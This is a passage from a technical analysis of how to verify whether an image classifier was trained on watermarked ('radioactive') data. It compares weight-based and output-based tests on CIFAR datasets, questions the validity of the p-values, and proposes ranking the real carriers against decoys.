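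Besides its p-value, the student route has the advantage that the verifier can train the student on unrelated images. To measure the loss gap, the verifier has to submit the marked pictures, which a dishonest company could match against the published dataset.

Both methods depend on small differences in probability, so they lose information when a service rounds its answers. Probabilities of 0.996 and 0.998 both become 1.00 at two decimal places, so that pair contributes nothing. If the service returns probabilities only for the top five classes, the verifier cannot calculate the loss on a picture whose true class is not among them. These are often hard pictures, where the carrier can make the most difference.

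*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* notes that a verifier who sees only the predicted labels cannot calculate the loss gap. In the invented example, if both classifiers always rank the true class first, they label all six images correctly and the verifier cannot tell them apart. Li and colleagues' stamped patterns avoid this problem because they are meant to change the predicted label.

A verifier could instead compare how much the original and the marked version can each be altered before the model's label for it changes, as in label-only membership inference. *OSLO* (2024) reports that existing methods of this kind find few training samples at low false-positive rates. Choquette-Choo and colleagues do not generally expect label-only attacks to beat those that use confidence scores, since a label contains strictly less information than the scores. One exception they found is when a model's owner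 deliberately distorts the scores to hide what was in the training data.

A student can also train on labels alone, but the two heron photos at 0.74 and 0.72 would then both be labeled "heron". The carrier would change a label only when the suspect was nearly undecided between two classes, so the verifier would need many more queries to detect the same trace. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested only students that had the full probabilities, so their p-values don't apply to a service that returns only labels.

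## Why did the output test succeed where the parameter test failed?

On ImageNet, the parameter test for radioactive data worked with 1% of the images marked, while the loss gap needed about 20%. When Tekgul and Asokan repeated both tests on smaller datasets, the loss gap was positive for all ten models trained on marked data, but the parameter test missed four of them.

They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 each, and subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10, 30 and 50 classes. For each of the five sets, they trained a clean ResNet-18 as the marker model. They then marked 10% or 20% of the images in every class and trained a new ResNet-18 on the whole set. For the parameter test, they used the ordinary test images for the alignment and counted a p-value below 5% (a logarithm of about −1.3) as a detection. For the output test,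 they counted any gap above zero as a detection.

The table gives the logarithms of the p-values and the loss gaps. The clean models are the five marker models.

| Training set | Training images | Parameter test: clean | 10% marked | 20% marked | Loss gap: clean | 10% marked | 20% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | −0.48 | −2.80 | −1.84 | −0.275 | 0.171 | 0.260 |
| 10-class subset | 5,000 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.25 | −3.430 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
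| 30-class subset | 15,000 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.667 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| 50-class subset | 25,000 | −0.40 | −1.61 | −5.78 | −0.992 | 0.077 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | −0.18 | −4.89 | −9.56 | −2.098 | 0.277 | 0.467 |

The parameter test failed on the 10-class and 30-class subsets at both marked fractions. Its four p-values were 0.33, 0.56, 0.39 and 0.54, which are typical of clean models. The clean 10-class model had a lower p-value (0.31) than both 10-class models trained on marked data.

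Since the loss is a logarithm, each gap corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A gap of 0.467 means the model gave the true class about 60% more probability, on a geometric average, on the marked version. For the smallest gap, 0.022, the difference was about 2%. The clean model for the same 10-class subset had a gap of −3.43, so it gave the true class about 1/31 as much probability on the marked versions.

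Three more clean models, all trained on the original CIFAR-10, also had negative gaps: −2.91 for a second ResNet-18, −2.57 for a DenseNet-121 and −0.17 for an AlexNet, an older and simpler design. Their p-values in the parameter test were 0.52, 0.12 and 0.53. So neither test raised a false alarm on any of the eight clean models.

### Which datasets are too small?

Tekgul and Asokan conclude that the parameter test is ineffective when a dataset has 30 classes or fewer, or 500 images or fewer per class. Their table contradicts both conditions. The test worked on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and on CIFAR-100 and the 50-class subset, which have only 500 images per class.

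The total number of training images fits the results better. The test failed with 5,000 and 15,000 images and succeeded with 25,000 and 50,000. Tekgul and Asokan mention that the method works better on larger datasets, but the simpler rule has spread. They repeat it in the slides for a workshop talk, *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise name few classes or few samples per class as the weakness of the parameter test in their survey, *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*. Tekgul's doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning* (Atli Tekgül, 2022), gives a slightly different limit, describing dataset marks as reliable only for big datasets with at least 30 classes, although the test failed on the 30-class subset.

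The difference matters to someone like the photographer. If the 50,000 bird pictures covered 200 species, there would be 250 pictures of each, and the parameter test should fail according to the rule. But the test gave strong evidence on CIFAR-100, which has the same total number of pictures and half as many classes. The result might be different for the photographer's pictures, but these results are no reason to give up on the parameter test.

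The results also appear to come from single runs, because Tekgul and Asokan give one value for each setting, with no error bars or mention of repeats. Chance seems to have had a noticeable effect on some of the values. On CIFAR-10, doubling the marked fraction weakened the parameter test's evidence, raising the p-value from 0.0016 to 0.015. On the 10-class subset, the model trained on 10% marked data was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the clean one, though marking should not improve accuracy.

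Other researchers have repeated some of the successes. The parameter test detected the marks in all 20 of Huang, Gong and Reiter's runs on CIFAR-100. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 five times with 10% of the images marked. The average gap was 0.202, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their printed formula seems to count pairs instead of averaging losses, but they describe the result as a loss difference, and it is close to the 0.171 in the table. Neither study covers the 10-class or 30-class subsets, so each of the four failures has still been observed in only one trained model.

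### Could the weights contain less evidence than the outputs?

Tekgul and Asokan call their result counter-intuitive because a verifier with the weights has strictly greater access than one who can only send queries. A verifier with the weights can also run the output test, so having them cannot explain why the parameter test failed.

Write θ for the suspect's weights and f(x; θ) for its output on an image x. Any output test is a rule T that turns a set of outputs into a verdict:

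verdict = T(f(x₁; θ), f(x₂; θ), …, f(xₙ; θ))

A verifier who has the weights θ can run the model on the same images and apply the same rule, so the output test T is also a test of θ. For each model, it gives the same verdict as it would from outputs alone, so its false-alarm rate and power are unchanged. The tests available to someone with the weights therefore include every output test, and at any given false-alarm rate, the most powerful test that uses the weights is at least as powerful as the most powerful one that uses only outputs.

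The argument compares the best tests at each level of access, and the cosine test is only one of many that a verifier could run on the weights. On the 10-class subset, a verifier with the weights could have run the suspect model on the marked pictures and their originals and found the same gap of 0.022. The failure was therefore due to the cosine test, as Tekgul and Asokan also suggest when they call it "not an optimal ownership verification technique".

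The argument holds only if the company hands over the weights its service really uses and the verifier has the same secret material in both cases. The published tests don't meet the second condition, because the output test uses the marked pictures and their originals, while the parameter test uses the carriers, the marker model and a set of held-out images. Comparing the tests therefore means comparing different secrets as well as different levels of access.

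Having the weights can even make the output test more reliable. A dishonest company could recognise the verifier's queries, and checking for them takes 10% of the time the model needs to answer, according to the slides by Tekgul and Asokan. They found that a verifier can distort the pictures to some extent and still get a successful result. A verifier who holds the weights doesn't need to distort them, because the company never sees the queries.

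Tekgul and Asokan therefore recommend running the output test first, even with full access, and using the parameter test to add a p-value or to check a negative result. A verifier who uses both tests must account for both when stating a false-alarm rate. If either result is enough for an accusation, the combined rate can be as high as the sum of the two tests' rates, and the rate for the loss gap is unknown.

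The argument does not explain why the cosine test missed the marks. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that the parameter test failed because, unlike the output test, it did not use marked images. They also link failure to small class counts but give no reason. The set-up and the published numbers suggest that the output test may have had to meet a lower standard, or that the parameter test may have had too few classes to pool or too few images for the alignment.

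### Did the output test just have a lower bar?

Any gap above zero counted as a success in the output test, while the parameter test required a p-value below 0.05. Part of the difference in results might therefore come from the output test's more lenient threshold.

A looser detection threshold would not have fixed the parameter test. Counting every p-value below 0.5 as a detection would have caught two of the four models the test missed, but it would also have flagged five of the eight clean ones. No threshold would have worked on the 10-class subset, because the clean model there had the lowest p-value of the three.

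The output test's success is harder to judge because its gap of 0.022 comes with no error rate. Eight clean models without a false alarm are too few to establish one. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 31%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the eight had a positive gap. If a suspect is ranked against eight comparable clean models and has the largest gap, its p-value is 1/9, or 0.11, so the output test would not meet the threshold set for the parameter test. A p-value of 0.05 requires 19 clean models. The 10-class subset has only one, which gives a p-value of 0.5.

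The gap also varies widely among clean models. The two clean ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 had almost the same accuracy (87.3% and 87.5%), but their gaps were −0.28 and −2.91. This makes it hard to estimate how often a clean model's gap would be above zero.

The results are, however, strong evidence that marking has some effect on the gap. Every marked-data model had a larger gap than every clean model for the same dataset. If marking had no effect, the chance that the two marked-data models would have the largest gaps would be 1 in 15 for CIFAR-10, which had six models, and 1 in 3 for each of the other four datasets, which had three models each. The chance of this happening in all five datasets would be 1 in 15 × 3⁴, or about 1 in 1,200.

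The clean models' gaps were also well below zero, the highest being −0.17, and on the 10-class subset the clean model and the marked-data models differed by about 3.45. Compared with these differences, a gap of 0.022 is much less marginal than it looks. But all the clean models had trained on the originals, and a model from a company that never used the pictures would probably have a gap closer to zero.

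Szyller and Asokan use a slightly higher threshold in their later work, treating the mark as ineffective when the gap is below 0.01. All ten gaps in the table also meet this threshold, but it is a chosen cutoff with no associated false-alarm rate.

### Did the parameter test have too few classes to pool?

Fisher's method detects a faint trace more easily when there are more classes, so the test might have missed a trace with ten classes that it would have found with 100.

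We can check this by working backwards from the published p-values. Each class contributes −2 ln p to Fisher's sum, and this contribution averages 2 by chance. The next table shows the average contribution implied by each published result and the number of test images available for the alignment.

| Training set | Classes | Test images | Average contribution, 10% marked | Average contribution, 20% marked |
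|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 10-class subset | 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 30-class subset | 30 | 3,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 50-class subset | 50 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

On the two subsets where the test failed, the average class contributed no more than expected by chance. If having too few classes were the only problem, the average class should have contributed about as much there as on the 50-class subset. At 20% marked, a contribution of 3.6 from each class would have been enough for detection on both subsets, with a p-value of about 0.0001 for 30 classes and 0.015 for ten.

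With 10% of the data marked, the number of classes pooled could explain the failures. In the 50-class subset, each class contributed 2.6 on average, which was just enough for detection (p = 0.024). The same average would have given a p-value of about 0.06 with 30 classes and 0.17 with ten.

These averages are rough, especially for ten classes, where chance can move the average by about 0.6 in either direction. The ten-class failure at 20% marked might be bad luck. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for 30 classes, because an average over more classes varies less. CIFAR-10 is also evidence against that explanation, since it has only ten classes but the highest average contribution in the table.

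The number of marked images per class also does not explain why the parameter test found the trace in the CIFAR-100 subsets with 50 and 100 classes but not in those with 10 or 30. The table shows that every subset had the same number, 50 at the lower fraction and 100 at the higher one.

### Did the alignment have too few images?

To align two ResNet-18s, the verifier has to estimate 512 coefficients for each of the suspect's features. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the 10-class subset has 1,000, or about two per coefficient. The 30-class subset has about six per coefficient, the 50-class subset about ten, and the two full datasets about 20.

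With so few images, the fit picks up accidental details of the sample, which lowers its cosine with the carrier. The loss is modest in the simplest case, where the features vary equally in all directions. Suppose the best linear map could explain 80% of the variation in a class's score. Estimating that map from 1,000 images would reduce the cosine by about 11%, and estimating it from 10,000 would reduce it by less than 1%. An 11% loss could not hide a trace as strong as the one in the 50-class subset.

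Real features, however, do not vary equally in all directions, which could make the problem much worse. A network trained to separate ten classes may place most of the variation between images along the nine or so directions that separate the class averages. A random carrier has, on average, less than 2% of its squared length in any given nine of 512 dimensions. The rest would then lie in directions along which ordinary images hardly differ, so the verifier has little basis for estimating how the suspect responds in them. If the features vary a tenth as much in one direction as in another, the error in the estimated coefficient is ten times as large.

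This would explain why CIFAR-10 did so much better than the 10-class subset. Both have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 has ten times as many test images, which would reduce the typical error in a coefficient more than fourfold. The explanation also fits the rest of the table, since the test failed with 1,000 and 3,000 images and succeeded with 5,000 and 10,000.

The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because all five datasets have exactly five training images for every test image, so any pattern in the number of test images also appears in the number of training images. A network trained on only 5,000 images might learn features too different from the marker model's for any linear map to translate, or it might learn the carriers less well.

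A simple follow-up could separate these causes by taking the model trained on the 10-class subset and fitting the map on all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. This is possible because alignment needs no labels, and the images do not have to belong to the suspect model's classes. If the p-value fell sharply, too few images would have been the problem. The false-alarm rate would not change, because the extra images are unmarked and carry no information about the carriers.

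The software may also have had a problem. Tekgul and Asokan modified the official code for radioactive data, and the preprint by Sablayrolles and colleagues describes the map in the wrong direction. If the code also applied the map in that direction, the test would have lost power on all five datasets. This might have hidden a weak trace in the smaller ones, but it would not by itself explain why dataset size mattered.

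### What did the marked images add?

Tekgul and Asokan argue that the parameter test failed because it did not use the marked images. They predicted that replacing the test set with marked images would lower the p-values, and it did for most of the datasets, but it is unclear whether those p-values are still valid.

The explanation fits the alignment problem. The two pictures in each pair differ only by the mark, so the output test directly measures how the suspect model responds to it. The parameter test has to infer that response from ordinary pictures, few of which differ much along the carriers. It also uses a linear map to translate the weights, which the output test doesn't need because it runs the suspect's whole network.

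The gap can come from the exact pixels that the model fitted or from the carriers that it learned, but the cosine test can detect only the carriers. If the gap on the small datasets came mainly from the exact pixels, the output test would have succeeded by detecting something that the cosine test doesn't measure.

Another of Tekgul and Asokan's experiments helps separate the two. They tested whether a company could remove the marks by training a copy of its own model. They made the copies by distillation, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures as the queries. The copies never trained on a marked picture, so they could not fit the marked pixels directly. The table compares the loss gaps of the original suspect models and their copies.

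| Training set | Suspect, 10% marked | Its copy | Suspect, 20% marked | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| 10-class subset | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.062 |
| 30-class subset | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| 50-class subset | 0.077 | −0.020 | 0.172 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.277 | −0.033 | 0.467 | 0.198 |

On CIFAR-10, the copies kept more than 90% of the gap, so most of it must have come from something they could learn from the suspect's answers to unrelated pictures. Learned carriers are the obvious candidate. On the 10-class subset, where the parameter test had failed, the copies had larger gaps than the suspects. This suggests that the models had learned the carriers there too, and that the parameter test did not detect them. The evidence would be stronger if Tekgul and Asokan had also tested copies of clean models. Those copies would not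 have trained on the originals either, so their gaps might be closer to zero than those of the clean models in the first table.

On CIFAR-100, the copies lost much more of the gap, so fitting the exact pictures may have contributed more there. With 10% marked, the copy's gap was negative, so the output test failed, but the parameter test still detected the marks (p = 0.0024). Tekgul and Asokan attribute the two negative gaps to the poor accuracy of the copies, which were 4.7 and 6.9 percentage points less accurate than the models they imitated. But the copy of the CIFAR-100 model with 20% marked had also lost 6.9 points, and its gap was positive (0.198).

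Szyller and Asokan provide further evidence that the gap does not depend only on memorising individual pictures. They combined the marks with differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise to the updates. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell only from 0.202 to 0.19. They explain that many marked images push the model in the same direction, so it can learn the mark even when no single image has much influence. The gap fell more on two sets of small greyscale images, from 0.284 to 0.091 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 0.191 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

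The CIFAR-10 result needs some caution because private training cut the model's accuracy from 85% to 35%. A model that is unsure of the right class responds more strongly to a small change in its score, which could have kept the gap large even if the model had learned less of the mark. Szyller and Asokan also do not report gaps for clean models trained privately.

Adversarial training removed the gap almost completely. In this method, the developer replaces every training image with a slightly altered version designed to mislead the model, so that the model learns to withstand such changes. The gap fell to 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.001 or less on the two greyscale sets, while accuracy remained close to that of the other models trained on marked data. When Szyller and Asokan then left the marked images unaltered, the gap on CIFAR-10 rose only to 0.004.

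A likely reason is the size of the alterations. On CIFAR-10, they could change each colour value by up to 10 levels out of 255, the same limit that Sablayrolles and colleagues set for their marks on ImageNet. A model that has learned to ignore all changes of this size will give nearly the same answer to a marked picture and its original, whatever it trained on. The output test therefore works only if the suspect model is sensitive to very small changes. Ordinary classifiers are, including all those that Tekgul and Asokan tested, but a company could have a legitimate reason to train a model to ignore such changes, as protection against misleading images.

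### Why was the order reversed on ImageNet?

The parameter test has far better conditions on ImageNet than on the small subsets of CIFAR-100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes to pool, and its validation set of 50,000 images provides about 98 images per coefficient for the alignment. With 1% of the training images marked, the published p-value of about 1 in 70,000 implies an average contribution of only 2.28 per class. With ten classes, the same average would have given a p-value of 0.30. The 10-class subset with 10% marked had almost the same average, at 2.2, so a trace too weak to detect with ten classes can be clear evidence when a thousand are pooled.

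Having more classes does not help the loss gap in the same way. The gap has to overcome the harm that the marks do to the model's predictions, which required marking about 20% of the data on ImageNet but no more than 10% on any of the CIFAR datasets. One possible reason is that the smaller datasets are easier to fit closely. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly nine per training image on ImageNet and 220 on CIFAR-10. Sablayrolles and colleagues conjecture in their preprint that models which overfit more also learn the mark more strongly. The results for the copies show that this must involve more than memorising pixels, and no experiment has varied dataset size while keeping everything else the same.

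Low image resolution could also help explain why the parameter test needed more marked data on CIFAR than on ImageNet. CIFAR images have 32 by 32 pixels, while the ImageNet models worked with 224 by 224, so a CIFAR image has about one forty-ninth as many pixels to carry a mark. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* suggests that radioactive data is far less effective on datasets with low resolution and few samples, such as CIFAR-10, and cites a report from a user of the official code. But resolution does not explain the two failures, because all five CIFAR datasets have images of the same size. It also does not fit the results for the loss gap, which worked at a lower marked fraction on the small images than on the large ones.

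## How do marked samples strengthen the parameter test, and can its p-values still be trusted?

The parameter test had missed marks that the output test found, so Tekgul and Asokan looked for a better way to use the weights. They fitted the alignment on the marked training images instead of the test images and left the rest of the parameter test unchanged. They conjectured that this would raise the cosine between the carriers and the suspect model's weights, and so lower the p-value.

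The table gives the logarithms of the p-values before and after the change, with the number of images available for each fit.

| Training set | Marked fraction | Test images | Result with test images | Marked images | Result with marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10,000 | −2.80 | 5,000 | −9.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 10,000 | −1.84 | 10,000 | −12.10 |
| 10-class subset | 10% | 1,000 | −0.48 | 500 | −0.39 |
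| 10-class subset | 20% | 1,000 | −0.25 | 1,000 | −0.86 |
| 30-class subset | 10% | 3,000 | −0.41 | 1,500 | −3.21 |
| 30-class subset | 20% | 3,000 | −0.27 | 3,000 | −9.18 |
| 50-class subset | 10% | 5,000 | −1.61 | 2,500 | −21.32 |
| 50-class subset | 20% | 5,000 | −5.78 | 5,000 | −26.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 10,000 | −4.89 | 5,000 | −72.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 10,000 | −9.56 | 10,000 | −102.16 |

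The p-value fell in nine of the ten cases. On CIFAR-100 with 10% marked, it fell from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to less than 10⁻⁷². The two models trained on the 30-class subset had looked clean, but now had p-values of 0.0006 and less than 10⁻⁹. The test still failed on the 10-class subset, with p-values of 0.41 and 0.14. In their workshop slides, Tekgul and Asokan describe the parameter test as restored, with p-values of 0.001 or less, but this is true only of the four datasets other than the 10-class subset.

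### Why the p-values fell

Something about the marked images themselves, not their number, must have made the difference. There were half as many marked images as test images with 10% of the data marked, and equally many with 20% marked.

To see what it could be, it helps to treat the alignment as a separate regression for each class. Row i of WM, the vector that the verifier compares with the carrier uᵢ, contains the coefficients with which the marker's features best predict the suspect's score for class i. The typical error in the estimated coefficient along a carrier is roughly

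σ / (s √n)

where n is the number of images and σ is the typical size of the part of the score that the marker's features can't predict. The remaining quantity, s, measures how much the images differ along the carrier in ways that their other features don't predict.

Ordinary images may hardly differ along a random carrier, which makes s small and the error large. Marking moves each image a different distance along the carriers, so s should be larger for a marked set. If s tripled, the error would fall to a third, and the verifier would need nine times as many ordinary images to match that. A marked set half the size of the test set would then still cut the error by more than half.

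The number of images still matters, and it can explain why the 10-class subset failed. With 10% marked, that subset has only 500 marked images, while each regression estimates 512 coefficients. Infinitely many maps then fit all 500 images perfectly. Least-squares programs usually return the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be very inaccurate when there are almost as many images as coefficients. In the simple case where fitting the map on 1,000 images would reduce the cosine with the carrier by about 11%, fitting it on 500 would reduce it by about 70%.

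The other results are also stronger with more marked images. The average contribution of a class to Fisher's sum, expected to be 2 by chance, was 2.1 with 500 marked images, 2.7 with 1,000, between 6.7 and 8.7 with 5,000, and about 10 with 10,000. The total seems to matter more than the number per class. With 10% marked, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 5,000 marked images, and their averages were 8.7 and 8.0, although CIFAR-10 has ten times as many per class. However, these are single runs, and a model with more marked images for the alignment also had more of them in its training data, so it may have learned the carriers better.

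### Why the p-value formula no longer applies

Tekgul and Asokan's conjecture doesn't explain why the cosine should rise only for models trained on marked data. If the change also raised the cosine for clean models, their p-values would fall too, and innocent companies would be accused.

The p-value formula requires the carriers to be independent of the map M. Sablayrolles and colleagues met this condition by fitting M on unmarked images. Fitting M on marked images breaks it, because the marks link each carrier to one class. For example, only the marked heron images are shifted along the heron carrier, so the fitted M may associate that carrier with herons even when the model is clean and has not learned the association.

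For example, suppose the marker model has two features and the heron carrier is (0, 1). Only the herons are marked, which raises each heron's second feature by one unit. The suspect is a clean model that gives every heron a heron score of 1 and every duck a score of −1, and the mark doesn't change these scores.

| Picture | Marker's features, original | Marker's features, marked | Clean suspect's heron score |
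|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Heron 2 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Duck 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Duck 2 | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | −1 |

With the originals, the best prediction of the heron score is 0.5 times the first feature and 0 times the second. In the marker's terms, the suspect's heron weight vector is (0.5, 0). Its cosine with the carrier is 0, which is the correct result for a model that has never seen a mark.

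With the marked pictures, the normal equations for the two coefficients a and b are

8a + 2b = 4
2a + 6b = 2

and the solution is a = 5/11 and b = 2/11. The weight vector is now about (0.45, 0.18), and its cosine with the carrier is 0.37. The suspect hasn't changed in any way. The tilt comes entirely from the choice of pictures for the fit.

Heron 2 and duck 1 show the cause most clearly. Their originals have the same marker features, so the marker model can't distinguish them, although the suspect can. After marking, they differ in the second feature, and the regression uses this difference to fit their different heron scores. If the first feature had predicted the heron score perfectly, the regression would have given the second no weight, and there would have been no tilt.

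In a real network, hundreds of other features help to predict the score, so the tilt should be much smaller than 0.37, but even a small tilt could cause a false accusation. Each carrier goes with its own class, so the tilts would tend to be positive in every class and add up in the pooled result. With 512 features and 100 classes, a cosine of 0.03 in each class is enough for a p-value of about 0.0002, and a cosine of about 0.09 would fully account for the p-value of 10⁻⁷² on CIFAR-100.

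The size of the tilt in Tekgul and Asokan's experiments is hard to guess. Their marker models had trained on the originals of the pictures used in the fit, so the marker's features probably separated the classes well and left little for the marks to explain. The photographer might have to use a marker model trained on other pictures, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did for Places205. Its features would separate herons from ducks less well, so the tilt could be larger.

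### What do the clean models show?

Lower p-values for models trained on marked data indicate a better test only if the p-values for clean models stay evenly spread between 0 and 1. Tekgul and Asokan report results for two groups of clean models after the change, but neither group's results establish whether this condition holds.

The five marker models had the same p-values as before, to three decimal places, but this would be true even if the tilt were severe in other clean models. When the suspect is the marker model itself, the two sets of features are identical, so the map that leaves every feature unchanged fits perfectly on any images, and marked images can't tilt the fit.

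The three other clean models, all trained on the original CIFAR-10, are more relevant. The p-value changed from 0.52 to 0.46 for the ResNet-18, from 0.53 to 0.54 for the AlexNet and from 0.12 to 0.14 for the DenseNet-121. None of these p-values is a false alarm, and the changes are much smaller than those for the models trained on marked data.

It isn't clear which images Tekgul and Asokan used for these three models. In their notation, a symbol for a set of pictures means the marked versions if it has a tilde and the originals if it doesn't. The column of results for the models trained on marked data has the tilde, but the column for the three clean models does not. If the notation is accurate, they used the originals to align the clean models. The originals contain no information about the carriers, so they couldn't have caused a tilt, and the three results would then provide no evidence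 about the problem. The caption also gives the marked fraction as both 10% and 20%, although there is only one value for each model.

The missing tilde may well be a mistake. It is also missing from the table of results for the unauthorised copies of the suspect models, and Tekgul and Asokan discuss those results alongside the marked-image results as if both came from the same procedure. The p-values in that table fell for all ten copies, which would be hard to explain if the fit had used unmarked originals.

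Even if the three clean models were tested with marked images, they would be weak evidence about datasets with more classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a tilt that would cause a confident false accusation with 100 classes could look normal there. The table's most impressive results are for 50 and 100 classes, where the only clean model is the marker.

The copies, which never trained on a marked picture, give some indirect evidence that the tilt doesn't fully explain the low p-values. On CIFAR-100 with 10% marked, the suspect's log₁₀ p-value was −72.11 and its copy's was −8.28. If the fit alone produced the low p-values, it should have done so for both models, since they classify the same marked pictures. Most of the difference probably reflects a trace that the suspect learned and the copy only partly inherited. But the suspect also trained on those pictures and their labels, so its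 scores would follow the classes more closely, which could make its tilt larger too. The copy's result, a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, could still reflect a substantial tilt.

The marked images very likely made the test more sensitive, but these results don't show how often it would flag a clean model. The p-value of 0.0006 on the 30-class subset, for example, might be much weaker evidence than it appears.

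### Ranking the real carriers among decoys

A verifier could get a valid p-value from marked images by comparing the real carriers with decoys instead of using the formula. Decoys are carriers drawn in the same way but never used in any published picture. The photographer would proceed as follows.

1. Draw 99 decoy sets of carriers, each with one random direction per species.
2. For each set, mark the same originals again, with the same marker model and the same settings as for the published pictures.
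3. Fit the alignment on the newly marked pictures, calculate the cosines with that set's carriers and pool them with Fisher's method.
4. Do the same for the real carriers and the published pictures, and rank the real result among all 100.

If the company never trained on the marked pictures, its classifier is no more connected to the real carriers than to the decoys. All 100 results then come from the same distribution, and the real carriers' result has a 1% chance of being the largest. The fit may tilt the weights towards the carriers being tested in each run, but this raises the decoys' results as much as the real one. In the two-dimensional example, a cosine of 0.37 would not look suspicious if the decoys had similar cosines.

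The ranking remains valid even if the company trained on the originals, since they are also independent of the carriers. However, the photographer has to treat the decoys exactly like the real set. If the published pictures went through JPEG compression, for instance, the decoys must as well.

None of this requires training a new classifier. For CIFAR-100 with 10% marked, using 99 decoy sets means marking 495,000 small images, running them through both networks and fitting 99 maps. The main drawback is that the p-value can't be lower than 1/(T + 1) with T decoys. That limit is 0.01 with 99 decoys and 0.001 with 999, so the method can't in practice produce a result like 10⁻⁷². But for an accusation, a p-value of 0.001 from a valid ranking is better evidence than a far smaller one from a formula whose main assumption doesn't hold.

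Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide a close precedent in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, which examines whether one language model derives from another. Their null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights. They make altered copies of one model by shuffling the order of its internal units, which under their assumptions gives weights that were just as likely to arise in training. They then compare each copy with the other model and rank the original pair's similarity among the results. Models fine-tuned from Llama 2, an open language model, had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. Earlier researchers had found that the raw distance between two models' weights was an unreliable sign of common origin, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that ranking corrects this by putting the distances on a common scale.

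They had a similar problem with alignment. To compare models with different designs, or models whose owner has deliberately rearranged the weights, they first match up the two models' internal units, after which the result is no longer guaranteed to be an exact p-value. They therefore calculated it for 141 pairs of independent models and found that the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The same check for dataset marks relies on at most three useful clean models.

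A larger check using decoys would take little compute. A researcher could take a single clean classifier, draw 1,000 sets of carriers, run the marked-image test with each and count how many p-values from the formula fall below 0.05. If about 50 did, the tilt would be negligible for that classifier and the formula might be good enough in practice, but it clearly would not be if 300 did. EleutherAI has separate programs for marking, training and detection on CIFAR-10, which would be a convenient place to start. The check would also need to cover datasets with 50 or 100 classes, where a small tilt distorts the result most.

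Another option is for the photographer to mark each held-out picture used for the fit with a carrier chosen at random, so that some ducks receive the heron carrier and some herons the owl carrier. These pictures would still vary along the carriers, which should help the fit, but the marks would no longer reveal the species. To get a p-value, the verifier would keep the map fixed, randomly reassign the carriers to the classes many times and rank the true assignment's result among the others. Under the null hypothesis, every assignment is equally likely to give the largest result. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million assignments, so the lowest possible p-value is far below 0.001. It is an open question whether this version would detect as much as Tekgul and Asokan's, because they tried only pictures that carried their own class's mark.

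A verifier who tests a language model on the same marked text that supplied the mark faces a problem similar to the one with images.

### Which test should a verifier run first?

Tekgul and Asokan recommend running the output test first and then the parameter test with marked images. The output test detected all ten models trained on marked data, while the parameter test detected six of them with test images and eight with marked images.

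The copies show how the parameter test can double-check a negative result. Two copies, from the 50-class subset and CIFAR-100 with 10% marked, had a negative loss gap. With marked images, the parameter test detected both (p = 0.018 and p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹). With test images, it would have missed the first (p = 0.065) and detected the second (p = 0.0024).

Using the parameter test to add confidence to a positive result is harder to defend, because the p-value from marked images has an unknown false-alarm rate. The verifier can keep the same order if it first fits the alignment on held-out images, for which the formula is valid. On CIFAR-100 with 10% marked, that p-value was already about 1 in 78,000, so an accusation wouldn't need the marked images. On the 30-class subset, the p-value was 0.39 with held-out images and 0.0006 with marked images, so the statistical case would depend entirely on the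 marked images. In that case, the verifier should rank the real carriers among decoys before making an accusation.

A verifier who uses both versions of the parameter test can keep their combined false-alarm rate at or below 5% by using a 2.5% p-value threshold for each, as long as the p-value from marked images comes from the ranking. The verifier can also use the loss gap to choose which models to investigate, but without a known false-alarm rate, a positive gap should not count as a detection by itself.

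## How can a test on outputs alone guarantee a low false-alarm rate?

A verifier who sees only outputs can guarantee a low false-alarm rate by testing for something that the dataset's owner chose at random before publishing. A threshold on the loss gap, or on any other measure of loss or confidence, cannot guarantee this because its false-alarm rate depends on how clean models behave.

Trying the test on other photos that weren't used in training doesn't reveal its false-alarm rate, as Zhang and colleagues show with an extreme case. Suppose a classifier trained without a certain heron photo has a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on chance in training. Its loss on every other unused photo is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would give a false alarm for half of all innocent companies, but a verifier who tried it on 1,000 other unused photos would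 report a rate of zero. The false-alarm rate is a probability over all the models the company might have trained without the heron photo, but the verifier has only one.

### Stronger signals without a guarantee

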